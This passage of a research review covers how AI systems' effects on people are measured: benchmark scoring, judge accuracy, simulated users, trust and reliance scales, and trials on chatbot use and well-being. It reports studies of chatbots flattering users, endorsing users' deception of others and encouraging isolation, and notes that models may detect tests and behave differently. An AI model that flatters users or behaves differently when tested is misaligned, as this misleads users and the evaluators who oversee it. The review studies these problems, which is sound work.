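The best and worst models were 15.9 points apart on showing desirable behaviour and 38.6 points apart on avoiding harmful behaviour. Training probably explains part of this difference. Every developer trains its models to be helpful, and many positive metrics reward the information and practical guidance that such training produces. Many negative metrics test how a model responds when a user keeps pushing for flattery, a diagnosis or a finished essay, and developers seem to have made more varied choices about how to handle these situations. On social relationships, where failures include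 using pet names and encouraging users to isolate themselves, models passed between 17.3% and 83.3% of the negative tests.

The scoring probably widens the gap too. A model can often pass a positive test by showing the behaviour once in six turns, but it generally has to avoid the behaviour in all six to pass a negative test. Suppose one model shows an unwanted behaviour in 5% of its replies and another in 15%, and that replies are independent. The first model avoids the behaviour throughout 0.95⁶ ≈ 74% of conversations and the second throughout 0.85⁶ ≈ 38%, so a difference of 10 points per reply becomes 36 points per conversation. If two models instead show a helpful behaviour in 50% and 40% of replies, they show it at least once in 98% and 95% of conversations, and the 10-point difference shrinks to 3.

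The judge also had written rules for handling conflicting evidence, so not every metric works exactly like this, but one of the team's case studies does. In it, GPT-5.6 Terra failed because it told a simulated user to turn down a job offer when pressed for a definite answer, even though it helped the user weigh up the offer before and after that one instruction.

Models averaged lower scores on ImpactBench's negative metrics than on its positive ones. The paper cautions that this doesn't prove that avoiding harm is harder, because the two sets of metrics test different behaviours. The models' rankings on the two sets were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.94.

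### How accurate the judge is

To check the judge, the team recruited 19 outside experts, who reviewed conversations for 18 of the 809 metrics. The judge's verdict matched the experts' majority verdict in 83.3% of cases.

Two raters who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

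A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The team reports a kappa of 0.667, so the judge achieved two thirds of the possible improvement over chance. Given the observed agreement of 0.833, this implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in half of the cases: (0.833 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.667.

The judge still differed from the experts in one case out of six. If its errors were equally likely in both directions, they would pull every model's score towards 50%, and a model that avoided harm in 90% of conversations would score about 77%. Such errors shrink the differences between models but usually don't change their ranking. Errors that favour one model's style of writing would be worse, because testing more conversations would not average them out. GPT-5.6 Luna was both the judge and one of the ten tested models, and it came second to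 its sister model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Sonnet 5, which played the users, came third on positive metrics. This doesn't show that the test favoured them, but using judges from several developers would have made the result easier to trust.

The experts are an imperfect standard. On the four metrics that had four or five reviewers for each conversation, two experts agreed between 44.4% and 73.3% of the time, depending on the metric. They agreed least about whether a model had supported a user's learning step by step. When experts disagree about what counts as the behaviour, a judge that matches the majority has matched only the most common opinion.

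The judge is also somewhat inconsistent. It scored the same 240 conversations three times, and all three verdicts matched in 82.5% of them. Even a consistent judge can give wrong results if it applies a bad definition. All ten models failed every conversation on seven negative metrics about intruding on users' planning, and the team says it needs to audit the definitions and the judgments before attributing these failures to the models.

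### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, one of the benchmarks that ImpactBench absorbed. Models answer 1,229 separate questions, with no simulated user. The questions cover seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith.

About 70% of the questions have a correct answer, and many of these come from existing exams. The health questions among them test knowledge of anatomy, medicine and nutrition, which a model can have without improving anyone's health. For the remaining questions, such as how to handle a moral dilemma, LLM judges acting as experts in each dimension score the model's advice.

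Each dimension has three component scores. The objective score is the percentage of correct answers. The subjective score is the judges' average rating of advice on that dimension. The tangential score rates answers to questions from other dimensions when they touch on this one, as when advice about retirement savings mentions talking to one's family. The dimension's score is their geometric mean:

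dimension score = (objective × subjective × tangential)^(1/3)

The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores, so a zero in any dimension would reduce the total to zero. Hilliard and colleagues chose this method to stop models from offsetting a serious weakness with strengths elsewhere. The penalty is small unless a score is very low. OpenAI's o3 model scored 72 overall, and a plain average of its seven dimensions would have been about 73. The gap was larger for faith, where its three component scores of 74, 43 and 25 have a geometric mean of 43 and a plain average of 47.

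The rubric gives a useless answer that defers or doesn't address the question the same minimum score as a harmful one. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model recognises when to defer to a human expert. That seems a serious gap for questions about health or money, where referring someone to a professional may be the best thing a model can do.

Hilliard and colleagues leave wider economic effects, such as job displacement and market disruption, out of scope, so the finance score covers advice to the person who asks. If a model gave an accountant excellent pension advice while helping the accountant's employer eliminate the job, the advice would raise the model's score and the job loss would not affect it.

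In 2025, o3 scored highest of 28 models with 72, short of the target of 90, which Hilliard and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. By June 2026, the top four of 36 models scored 83 to 84, according to the *FAI Insights Report* (2026) by Gloo, the technology company that directed the research. All four were OpenAI models: the Pro versions of GPT-5.2, 5.4 and 5.5, and the open-weight GPT OSS 120B.

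The two sets of scores may not be comparable, so the apparent rapid progress may not be real. The average faith score was 35 in the 2025 paper and 80 in June 2026. The original scores also range from 44 to 72 in the paper, but from the high 40s to the high 80s in an earlier edition of Gloo's *Flourishing AI Insights Report*.

Repeated tests of the same model can give different results. Gloo tested five models in both December 2025 and June 2026 with an identical configuration. Two Claude models had the same overall scores both times. GPT-5.1's overall score fell from 83 to 79, and its accuracy on character questions with fixed answers dropped from 83% to 37%. Gloo suspects the judge models may have changed between tests, but that can't explain a drop on questions marked against an answer key, so either GPT-5.1 or something else in the testing process must have changed.

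Scores depend even more on how the testers define a good life. Gloo also runs a version of the benchmark based on a Christian worldview, in which the average faith score falls from 80 to 50.

### Whether scores predict what happens to people

Few benchmark developers have done much to show that their scores measure what they appear to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024. About 22% of the benchmarks had no definition of what they measured, and almost half of the definitions given for the others were contested. Only 16.0% of the developers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half offered some evidence of validity, which could be as little as a suggestion that their design captured users' intentions better. ImpactBench does better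 than most on these points because it defines each metric and reports uncertainty. But its conversations involve no real users, so its scores can't show whether anyone becomes more independent or less lonely.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a trial published in *Nature Medicine*, shows how large the gap can be. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios to work through as if they had fallen ill at home. Doctors helped write the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they liked. Participants had to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do, such as calling a doctor or going to hospital.

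Tested alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure. Bean and colleagues also ran the test with simulated patients. They report that neither these simulations nor standard medical question sets predicted the failures they saw with real people.

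The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* reports that participants often didn't know what to tell the model. Small changes in wording, such as saying a headache had come on "suddenly", could greatly change the answer. The models also mixed good and bad suggestions, which people struggled to tell apart.

Doctors deal with the first of these problems by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis. A test that gives a model a complete, well-written case removes much of the need to ask questions.

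The trial shows that a model can score 95% on its own and still give its users no measurable advantage. But the participants were acting out illnesses, and all three models are now old. Newer ones may ask better questions. The team's online summary says that people are better off without chatbots, which goes further than the finding that chatbot users did no better than the control group.

The problem also occurs outside medicine. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 exam questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning into conversations between people and chatbots. The correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and the accuracy of people using it was only about 0.45. If the two measured the same thing, the expected correlation would be 0.88 to 0.94. GPT-4o working alone beat the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B by 25 points on average, but its lead shrank to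 between 5 and 9 points when people used the models. People sometimes left out details that GPT-4o needed, and they sometimes caught mistakes, which Llama made more often.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

Simulated users capture some of the interaction that tests without users miss, but they don't behave quite like real people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people carried out 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent, and then 31 models played the customer. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulated customers were too cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration. They also tended to give all their information at the start, which the participants in the medical trial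 failed to do. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real people.

A test's result can also depend on which model plays the user. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that the same customer-service agent's success rate changed by almost 9 points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7 as the simulated customer. ImpactBench used one simulator throughout, which makes its comparisons between models fairer, but a different simulator might have produced different pass rates. Experts on the team chose Claude Sonnet 5 as the simulator because its messages seemed the most realistic. They did not compare its behaviour with that of real users in the same scenarios.

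In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real ones. They asked 530 people from 52 countries to talk with four versions of a chatbot and rank them, then had GPT-4o play each person using that person's profile. On average, the simulated users ranked the four versions in the same order as the real ones. They were much less accurate for individuals, picking a person's favourite 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess. The favourite in a person's ranking matched the favourite in that person's separate ratings of the same conversations 68.8% of the time.

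Two of their findings bear directly on tests of well-being. First, real people's conversations about their emotional well-being were the most varied of any topic, but the simulated ones were very similar to one another, so a test built on them could miss the unusual person who is most at risk. Second, when a real user became more sycophantic, so did the chatbot on its next turn, but when a simulated user did, the chatbot became less sycophantic. A test with simulated users could therefore miss a spiral of flattery and agreement that happens with real people.

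The direction of the error depends on how researchers instruct the simulator. Cooperative simulated customers make a product look better than it is, and simulated users told to provoke failures, as in ImpactBench, may make it look worse. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. ImpactBench tried to prevent this but could not rule it out.

### Why researchers use simulated tests anyway

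By the time the medical trial appeared in print, companies had replaced the models in it with newer ones. ImpactBench covered ten recent models at once, and its team can run the same scenarios on later ones. Every model also faces a comparable situation, which is hard to arrange with real users because they ask different things. The scripted moves help keep the conversations comparable. With the moves, pairs of repeated conversations differed 6.1% of the time in which parts of the scenario they covered, compared with 18.9% without them.

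Simulation also lets researchers test situations in which it would be wrong to experiment on people, such as how an untested chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager. A company can find a dangerous reply and correct it before anyone receives it. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verily, a health technology company, tested a fixed version of a symptom-guidance tool on synthetic patients and had physicians review the results before using the tool with real patients.

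These are good reasons to run simulated tests first, but they don't make the results valid. Researchers can improve validity by checking simulations against people. Chang and colleagues trained a simulator on some of their real conversations, which raised the correlation between its predictions and people's actual accuracy on new questions by 0.22 to 0.26.

Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared the results of an entire automated test with people's impressions. They had a model play the user in five-turn conversations and used judge models from three developers to detect 13 human-like behaviours, such as claiming to have feelings. They measured a fourteenth, speaking in the first person, by counting pronouns. For most of the behaviours, more than half of the first appearances came after the opening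 turn, so a single-question test would have missed them. They then had 1,101 people talk with either a very human-like chatbot or a much less human-like one, and people's impressions matched the automated test's predictions.

That checks how people see a chatbot but doesn't show how the chatbot affects their lives. Researchers could extend the same design by randomly assigning people to models that score high or low on ImpactBench's emotional-dependence metrics, then measuring their dependence and loneliness a few months later. If the groups didn't differ, a company would have little reason to choose between models based on those scores.

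## Experiments on trust and reliance

In a typical experiment on trust, researchers give people advice from an AI system. They measure trust by asking people how much they trust it, and reliance by recording whether they follow the advice. Experiments that measure both usually find only a weak relationship between them.

### Trust questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven are positive, such as "I am confident in the system", and five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive". Many researchers reverse the negative ratings, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and average all 12.

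In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and two universities tested whether the scale works for modern AI. They gave 540 Americans short descriptions of AI systems, such as a self-driving car or an assistant for choosing a phone plan. Some people read about a system that performed well or treated its user fairly, and others about one that didn't. People trusted the better systems more, by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations. This is a very large difference, though the contrasts between the systems were fairly obvious. Statistical models that included trust scores explained more than 70% of the variation in whether people said they would follow the system's recommendation. However, nobody in these studies used a system, and the CSIRO team acknowledges that people don't always do what they intend.

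Twelve questions are too many to ask repeatedly during a task, so the team also tested a short form with three items, on how confident people are in the assistant, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it. In two further studies, with 362 people, the short form distinguished good systems from bad ones and predicted intentions about as well as the full scale. None of its items mentions honesty or fairness. Scores still fell when the assistant treated users unfairly, but a company couldn't tell from lower scores whether users thought its product was inaccurate or was working against them.

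Averaging all 12 items of the full scale may also be a mistake. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, showed 1,485 Americans videos of a trustworthy and an untrustworthy AI. One of the untrustworthy AIs was a chatbot that said 50 was bigger than 5,000. A statistical model that treated all the items as measuring one construct fitted the ratings poorly. A model with separate constructs for trust and distrust fitted better, although it still missed one of the team's targets for a good fit. The team therefore recommends reporting separate scores for trust and distrust.

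Suppose someone finds an AI system very capable but suspects its maker's motives, and rates every positive and every negative statement 6. After the negative ratings are reversed, the average is (7 × 6 + 5 × 2) / 12 = 4.3. Someone with no opinion who rates everything 4 gets 4.0. These single scores are nearly the same, but separate scores for trust and distrust would reveal that the first person has more of both. The CSIRO team also found two groups of items, but cautions that the split could come from the negative wording rather than from a real difference between trust and distrust.

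### What a high trust score can mean

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, developed the Human-AI Trust Scale to measure trust in AI systems that people use for company as well as for tasks. They began with 72 statements, 63 from existing questionnaires about trust in machines and in people and nine from interviews, and used the answers of 1,546 people in China and the United States to reduce them to 22. Answers from a second sample of 1,426 people supported dividing the scale into four parts: competence trust, affective trust, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. The affective items include "AI is my close friend" and "I feel that the AI is a part of me".

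Trust on this scale correlated with AI literacy (0.59), how often people used generative AI (0.44) and how addicted to it they felt (0.38). Sun and colleagues count these correlations as evidence of validity, because people who trust AI should also use it more. That is reasonable if the aim is to describe users, but the correlation with addiction is a reason for companies not to treat a high score as a sign that their product is good for people.

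The correlation of 0.59 between trust and AI literacy shows that people who trust AI tend to feel competent with it. It doesn't show whether they trust AI because they understand it and have learned what it does well, since the literacy questionnaire asked them to rate their own abilities. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies that compared people's ratings of their AI literacy with their results on a test, and found an average correlation of only 0.055. All three came from one research programme, so the evidence is thin. The paper also describes a test of 800 adults in Israel in which those who knew more about AI's role in society, and about how to judge knowledge claims, trusted generative AI less.

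A high trust score can also reflect attachment. Someone who strongly agrees that AI is a close friend may have found comfort in it, be unable to stop using it, or both. The evidence on addiction comes from a single question, and its correlation of 0.38 with trust means that trust and feeling addicted share only about 14% of their variation. Still, a companion app could raise its users' trust scores by making them more dependent on it.

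Some people may also choose high numbers on every question, which would inflate correlations between questionnaires. But this can't fully explain the correlations, because people with higher trust reported less loneliness (a correlation of −0.31).

Reporting the four parts separately would help distinguish these cases. When Sun and colleagues grouped people by their pattern of answers, 6.0% had high confidence in AI's competence but little affection for it. Another 3.7% scored high on every kind of trust and also thought AI was risky. Comparing countries is harder because Chinese and American respondents with the same underlying trust answered some items differently. A gap between the countries' average scores may therefore partly reflect how people use the scale. National trust surveys can have the same problem.

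### Measuring reliance

Researchers often measure reliance by the agreement rate, the share of decisions in which a person's final answer matches the AI's. But this rate also includes cases where the person ignored the advice and reached the same answer independently. To measure the switch rate, which avoids this problem, researchers have people answer before and after seeing the AI's advice, and count how often those who initially disagreed with the AI change to its answer.

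Neither rate takes account of whether the AI was right. Two further measures do, and Raees and Papangelis found at least one of them in about half of the 22 studies they reviewed:

relative AI reliance = correct switches to the AI / all cases where the AI was right and the person was at first wrong

relative self-reliance = correct refusals to switch / all cases where the person was at first right and the AI was wrong

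Suppose a person answers 200 yes-or-no questions and disagrees with the AI on 60 of them. The AI is right in 40 of these cases, and the person switches in 30. The person's first answer is right in the other 20, and they keep it in 8. Then:

relative AI reliance = 30 / 40 = 0.75

relative self-reliance = 8 / 20 = 0.40

This person relies heavily on the AI but is only slightly more likely to follow good advice than bad. They switch to the AI's answer in 75% of the cases where they should and 60% of the cases where they shouldn't. They end up with 38 of the 60 disputed questions right, compared with 20 if they had ignored the AI and 40 if they had always followed it. The advice helped them a great deal, but their judgement about when to take it made the result slightly worse than if they had always followed it.

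These measures need a lot of data. With only 20 cases, a measured relative self-reliance of 0.40 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.22 to 0.61. Many experiments use 15 or 20 questions in total, and the AI gets only a few of them wrong, so the scores are imprecise for any one person and researchers have to average over many people.

### Three views of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis identify three views of what counts as appropriate reliance. The traditional view, which ten of the 22 studies use, considers only the advice and the final answer. The appropriateness view, also used in ten, is the source of the two formulas above and considers only cases where the person and the AI at first differed in correctness. The dominance view, used in two, is about the AI's influence over people and whether it improves their decisions or makes them worse. The three views classify the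 same events differently:

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
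| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

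The choice of view can change the result a lot. In the example, suppose that the person and the AI were both right from the start on the other 140 questions. On the traditional view, the person relied appropriately in 38 + 140 = 178 of 200 cases, or 89%, because the easy questions hide the poor performance on the 60 disputed ones. On the appropriateness view, only the disputed questions count, and the figure is 38 of 60, or 63%.

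Switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one counts as a beneficial kind of "over-reliance" under the dominance view, but as appropriate reliance under the traditional view. Two studies that report over-reliance rates may therefore have counted different behaviors.

### Whether trust predicts reliance

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office. Participants saw data on 15 students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI system advised them and was wrong about four of the students. Afterwards, participants filled in a trust questionnaire.

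People who reported more trust followed the AI slightly more. Reported trust had a correlation of 0.25 with both the agreement rate and the switch rate, so it shared only about 6% of its variation with either. Participants who felt they knew little about the subject reported less trust in the AI but relied on it about as much as the others did. Spillner and colleagues conclude that reported trust and reliance are distinct and that researchers should measure both.

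Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, tried to measure trust better with a questionnaire about one specific piece of advice. In their study, 385 people in the UK each read a description of a patient's symptoms and chose between seeking emergency care, seeing a doctor within days and waiting. Participants then read advice from OpenAI's o3 model, chose again and rated their trust in the advice. The analysis of reliance covered the 146 people whose first choice had differed from the AI's.

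| Study | Trust measure | Behaviour | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillner and colleagues | Human-Computer Trust questionnaire | Agreement rate | 0.25 |
| Spillner and colleagues | Human-Computer Trust questionnaire | Switch rate | 0.25 |
| Kopka and colleagues | New health-advice scale | Switching to the AI's advice | 0.35 |
| Kopka and colleagues | 12-item Trust in Automation Scale | Switching to the AI's advice | 0.24 |
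| Kopka and colleagues | General tendency to trust technology | Switching to the AI's advice | 0.07 |

With 146 people, the new scale's lead over the 12-item scale could be due to chance, though it makes sense that questions about a specific piece of advice would predict behaviour better than questions about technology in general. Participants also rated their trust after deciding, and someone who has just followed advice may report trusting it to seem consistent. However, the correlations could also be too low, because each person made only one relevant decision, and a single yes-or-no decision is a noisy measure that tends to weaken correlations. Noise is unlikely to be the full explanation for weak correlations, since Spillner and colleagues observed 15 decisions per person and still found a weak relationship.

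Kopka and colleagues counted a switch as reliance whether or not the advice was right. A scale that predicts who will take advice could therefore predict equally well who will take bad advice.

Combining results from different versions of a system can also mislead. In an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between trust and following the AI's advice across all participants, but negative correlations, from −0.17 to −0.35, within the groups that saw different kinds of explanation. This reversal can happen if the groups differ greatly in both average trust and average reliance. The result is unusual enough that other researchers should try to replicate it before anyone builds on it.

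### Trust calibration

The CSIRO experiments and those of Scharowski and colleagues show that trust rises when a system gets better and falls when it gets worse. They don't show that trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches what the system can do, because a trust score of, say, 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy. Researchers could instead ask people to estimate how often a system is right. Someone who guesses 90% for a system that is right 73% of the time overestimates it by 17 percentage points.

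People can estimate a system's accuracy perfectly and still use it badly. *Questioning trust in AI research* (Schrills, Franke and colleagues, 2026) found that people's reliance on an AI matched the reliability the researchers had told them it had. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and a person matches this by following it on a random 80% of them. They will be right when they follow good advice (0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions) and when they reject bad advice (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), so they will score 68%, compared with 80% if they had always followed it. To do better than the AI, people have to work out which of its answers are wrong, and knowing its overall accuracy doesn't tell them that.

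Trust may also change without any change in behaviour. A review of experiments in risky settings, *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, concludes that when people report less trust in a system, they don't consistently rely on it less. Few of the studies it covers measured what people did after the system's performance got worse.

Most of this evidence comes from brief experiments with simple advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices at the task and seven used simulated AI. Chatbots give people much richer evidence of their competence, but they can also persuade people with confident or emotional language. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), earlier research has not established how people calibrate their trust in advice over repeated, natural conversations.

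### Whether measuring trust changes it

Asking people about something they are about to do can change what they do, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. Someone who has just answered 12 questions about whether an AI is deceptive might check its next answer more carefully. A trust questionnaire could therefore alter the reliance that researchers want to observe.

Schrills and colleagues tested whether the timing and length of a trust questionnaire affect how often people agree with an AI. In their experiment, 149 people identified patterns in pictures of geometric shapes with an AI's help. Some answered the questionnaire before the first set of pictures and others only before the second, and the questionnaire was either long or short. Neither timing nor length had an effect. The correlations between trust and reliance were also notably low.

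This is reassuring for researchers who use questionnaires during an experiment, but the study was small. With two groups of about 75, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.46 standard deviations, and could easily have missed a smaller one.

Experiments disagree on whether asking people for their own answer before showing them an AI's reduces over-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues found that it did, presumably because it made people think for themselves. Spillner and colleagues later randomly assigned about half of their participants to make a prediction before seeing the AI's, and found that the odds of accepting wrong advice were about 58% higher in this group. Explanations of the AI's advice raised reported trust in this group and lowered it slightly among the other participants.

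Both formulas for appropriate reliance require people to answer before they see the advice. Most chatbots and decision tools don't ask users for their own answer first, and doing so may make people rely on the advice more, or less, than they would in ordinary use. An experimenter could check for this effect by also running a group that sees the advice immediately and comparing how often each group accepts wrong advice.

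### Flattery

Researchers can measure people's trust in an AI after a conversation about a family quarrel, even though such a quarrel has no known correct answer. But people may trust the AI mainly because it agrees with them.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people each a moral judgement by an AI, with its written reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and some left out an important step, contradicted itself or included invented details. The correlation between people's trust in the system and their agreement with its verdict was 0.82. People who noticed errors trusted the system less, but many didn't notice them. Participants reported an error in 69% of explanations with a contradiction, but only 39% of those with a missing step. Confident wording, such as "without doubt", made people less likely to report errors but did not change their trust,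 so a trust questionnaire alone would not have detected this effect.

The correlation can't show which came first, since people might agree with a system because they trust it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of agreement directly in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants in total, they then gave people either flattering or less flattering responses about a personal conflict. In one experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

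People who received the flattering responses became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the responses as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer comparing the two versions by trust scores or user ratings would have chosen the one that made people less willing to repair the relationship. Developers do face this pressure, and OpenAI had to withdraw an overly flattering model in 2025.

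Cheng and colleagues assigned the responses at random, so people in the two groups should on average have been equally at fault. The difference in their willingness to repair the conflict therefore came from the responses, not from one group having less reason to apologise. A limitation is that the study measured what people said they were willing to do, not whether they later did it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that neither AI nor human advice changed people's behaviour when they had an incentive, even though they preferred the AI's advice. Flattery might likewise affect people's stated willingness to repair a conflict more than their behaviour.

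Flattery is also hard to measure by asking users. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* includes a questionnaire on perceived sycophancy, with items such as "The advisor reassured me that my initial plan was good". But an honest advisor would also get a high score from someone whose plan was good. To tell honesty from flattery, researchers could have people bring the same chatbot both good and bad plans and see whether it praises them all.

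## Randomised trials of AI use and personal well-being

A single flattering conversation with a chatbot can leave people less willing to make up after a quarrel, but people who confide in chatbots often do so repeatedly. To study the effects of repeated use, researchers have begun to run trials that last for weeks. They randomly assign people to use AI in different ways or not at all, so that the groups start out similar on average, and later compare the groups' loneliness, mood or life satisfaction.

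The trials use many different scales, so researchers often report standardised effects:

standardised effect = (average in one group − average in the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small, and most of the effects on well-being in these trials are no larger.

### Different styles of chatbot

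In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or any topic they chose. They measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that causes trouble elsewhere in life. They detected no significant effect of either the voice or the topic.

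However, participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use makes people lonely, because the team did not randomly assign the amount of use. Some people averaged one minute a day and others nearly 28, and they probably differed in other ways. For example, a man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, even if ChatGPT has no effect on his loneliness. Adjusting for how lonely he was at the start wouldn't solve this, because the break-up came later. Loneliness may also lead people to use chatbots, as it did in a 12-month panel described in 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. To test the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to five minutes a day and others to, say, 30.

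*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, the first version of the paper, did report effects of the assigned styles. For example, people who used voice were slightly less lonely than those who used text, after adjusting for time spent with the chatbot. But this adjustment can introduce bias because the style itself affected how long people talked, with an average of 6.2 minutes a day in the expressive-voice group and 4.4 in the text group. Someone who spent six minutes a day on text was therefore keener than most of their group, while someone who spent six minutes on expressive voice was typical of theirs. Comparing these two people undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

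Loneliness also fell slightly across the whole sample during the four weeks. As Fang and colleagues acknowledge, every participant used a chatbot, so the fall could have come from the season or the holidays.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. They assigned participants to discuss personal dilemmas with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to a control group that only filled in surveys. People who used the flattering version rated their satisfaction with social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version, a standardised effect of 0.20. They spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and the three versions did not differ in their effect on mood.

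Flattery seems to have changed how people judged their social lives more than what they did. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot, compared with 0.13 points in the flattering group. People with a smaller gap tended to be less satisfied with their social lives. Ibrahim and colleagues had listed social satisfaction as an exploratory outcome, so the finding needs replication. The study also used topics where uncritical agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Flattery about safer topics might have had less effect.

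Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how much a chatbot acted like a friend to its user. They found a pattern in the internal activity of the model Llama 3.1 70B that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, expressing emotions and confiding in the user. By adding or subtracting this pattern in different amounts, they made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm. 2,028 British adults each talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

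The warmer versions made people more attached. Their users reported 6 points more sadness on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and 5.8 points more desire for AI companionship in future. The 95% confidence interval for the second effect, roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, was 3.2 to 8.5 points.

Warmth had no detectable effect on health. Kirk and colleagues combined several questionnaires into two scores, one for emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) and one for social health (loneliness and social ties). The difference was 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) in emotional health and 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) in social health. These intervals are narrow, so the trial is good evidence that a warmer chatbot makes little difference to average health over four weeks. This comparison can't show whether using a chatbot at all affects health,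 because everyone in it used one.

Users rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more after the twentieth. A developer who compared the versions after one conversation would overestimate how much people would prefer the warm ones a month later.

The topic of conversation did affect emotional health. After four weeks, people who discussed emotional matters scored 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed politics (−0.11 to −0.01). To find out whether the emotional conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people in a separate study who had talked with the AI only once. Those who discussed emotional matters were no worse off than these people, and those who discussed politics were slightly better off. This suggests that political conversations helped a little and emotional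 ones had no effect. But people were not randomly assigned between the two studies, so this evidence is weaker than that from the main trial.

### Advice compared with chat about hobbies

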